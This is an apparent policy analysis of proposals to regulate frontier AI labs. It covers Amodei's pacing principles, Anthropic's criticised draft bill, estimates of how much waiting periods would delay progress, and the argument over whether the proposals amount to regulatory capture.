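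Respondents may think the government is the right body for the job even though they expect it to do the job badly. That view is coherent, since people can think a court is slow and often wrong and still prefer it to letting the two sides settle a dispute by force. Verasight's question also offered only the government or the companies, and some respondents might have preferred a court or an independent agency.

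A poll can show that a practice lacks public acceptance, and 16% is a very low figure for a system in which companies usually do have the final say. In a democracy, such a result also gives legislators a reason to act. But a poll can't show that a particular rule would work, and it can't replace the vote that turns a preference into law. An American poll also can't show what people in other countries would accept.

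### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's November essay is the most detailed recent attempt by a lab's leader to give part of this power away. It proposes five principles. Labs would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. Evaluators would work inside every lab. Labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. An agency could block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

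The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) observes in *AI* that the power to stop training is close to a licensing requirement for training. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, specify no government role or means of enforcement in their essay.

Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had asked for much less. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quote the later proposals at length.

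| | October draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | Agencies, or third parties they license |
| What the government can stop | A model's release or use | Releases, internal use and training |
| When | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | An unacceptable risk to the public |
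| Who decides | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Federal law overrides some of them | States can go further in most areas |

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill could have made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least troublesome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have had to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

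Calvin's point seems slightly unfair, since a court could only reach that stage after hearing evidence of an imminent disaster. After June, Anthropic also had good reason to want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. A court hearing is a fair procedure, but combined with such a narrow definition of danger and limits on state law, it would have left few ways to stop a model whose risks were serious but not yet imminent.

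Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as adding that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. The November essay is closer to the critics' position on testing, blocking and state law, so their criticism may have influenced Anthropic. The next draft Anthropic gives Congress will be better evidence of what it wants, because an essay is easier to write than a bill.

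Anthropic has voluntarily started on a few of the measures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next, though Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

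Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development, estimates that the full waiting period would delay the complete automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks, and the six-week postponement would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These numbers come from the group's own model and are very uncertain. Lifland wants a pause and an international agreement instead, but supports the first three principles. He thinks giving the government a power to block is better than trusting companies with the decision.

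### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. He argues that compliance has fixed costs that large labs can afford and small companies can't, so strict rules protect the leading companies.

The strength of this argument depends on whom the law covers. Lawfare notes that bills can spare smaller labs by applying only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million, although startups dispute that such exemptions free them from the burden. Sacks worries in particular about the many small custom models that businesses now build, but a law limited to frontier models need not cover most of them. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates see risks in small models too, especially ones that people can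 download and alter, and a generous exemption would leave those risks unaddressed.

Karpf makes almost the opposite complaint. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that Amodei's September proposals all benefited Anthropic and amounted to industry self-regulation. A company gains when the law forces its rivals to do what it already does. On this view, the danger is that the rules will be too soft, and the October draft is good evidence for that concern.

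OpenAI's record raises the same suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a developer's blueprint from June, apparently OpenAI's, that would write several state laws into federal law and stop states from going further. A single national rule is simpler to follow, but it also means a company has only one legislature to persuade.

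The charge fits the November proposals less well. The waiting period would probably set the leading lab back most, since it has the best model to use for research. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have complied with the law, which someone seeking protection would be unlikely to ask for. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the October draft, strongly agrees with him on liability and state laws, and Amodei's motives matter less when critics with nothing to gain support his proposals.

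Any of this would need Congress to act. According to Parekh, Democrats take control of both houses in January, and their senators are preparing a broad AI bill. The bill would still need the signature of the president, whose adviser has called the leading proposal a scheme to protect large companies.
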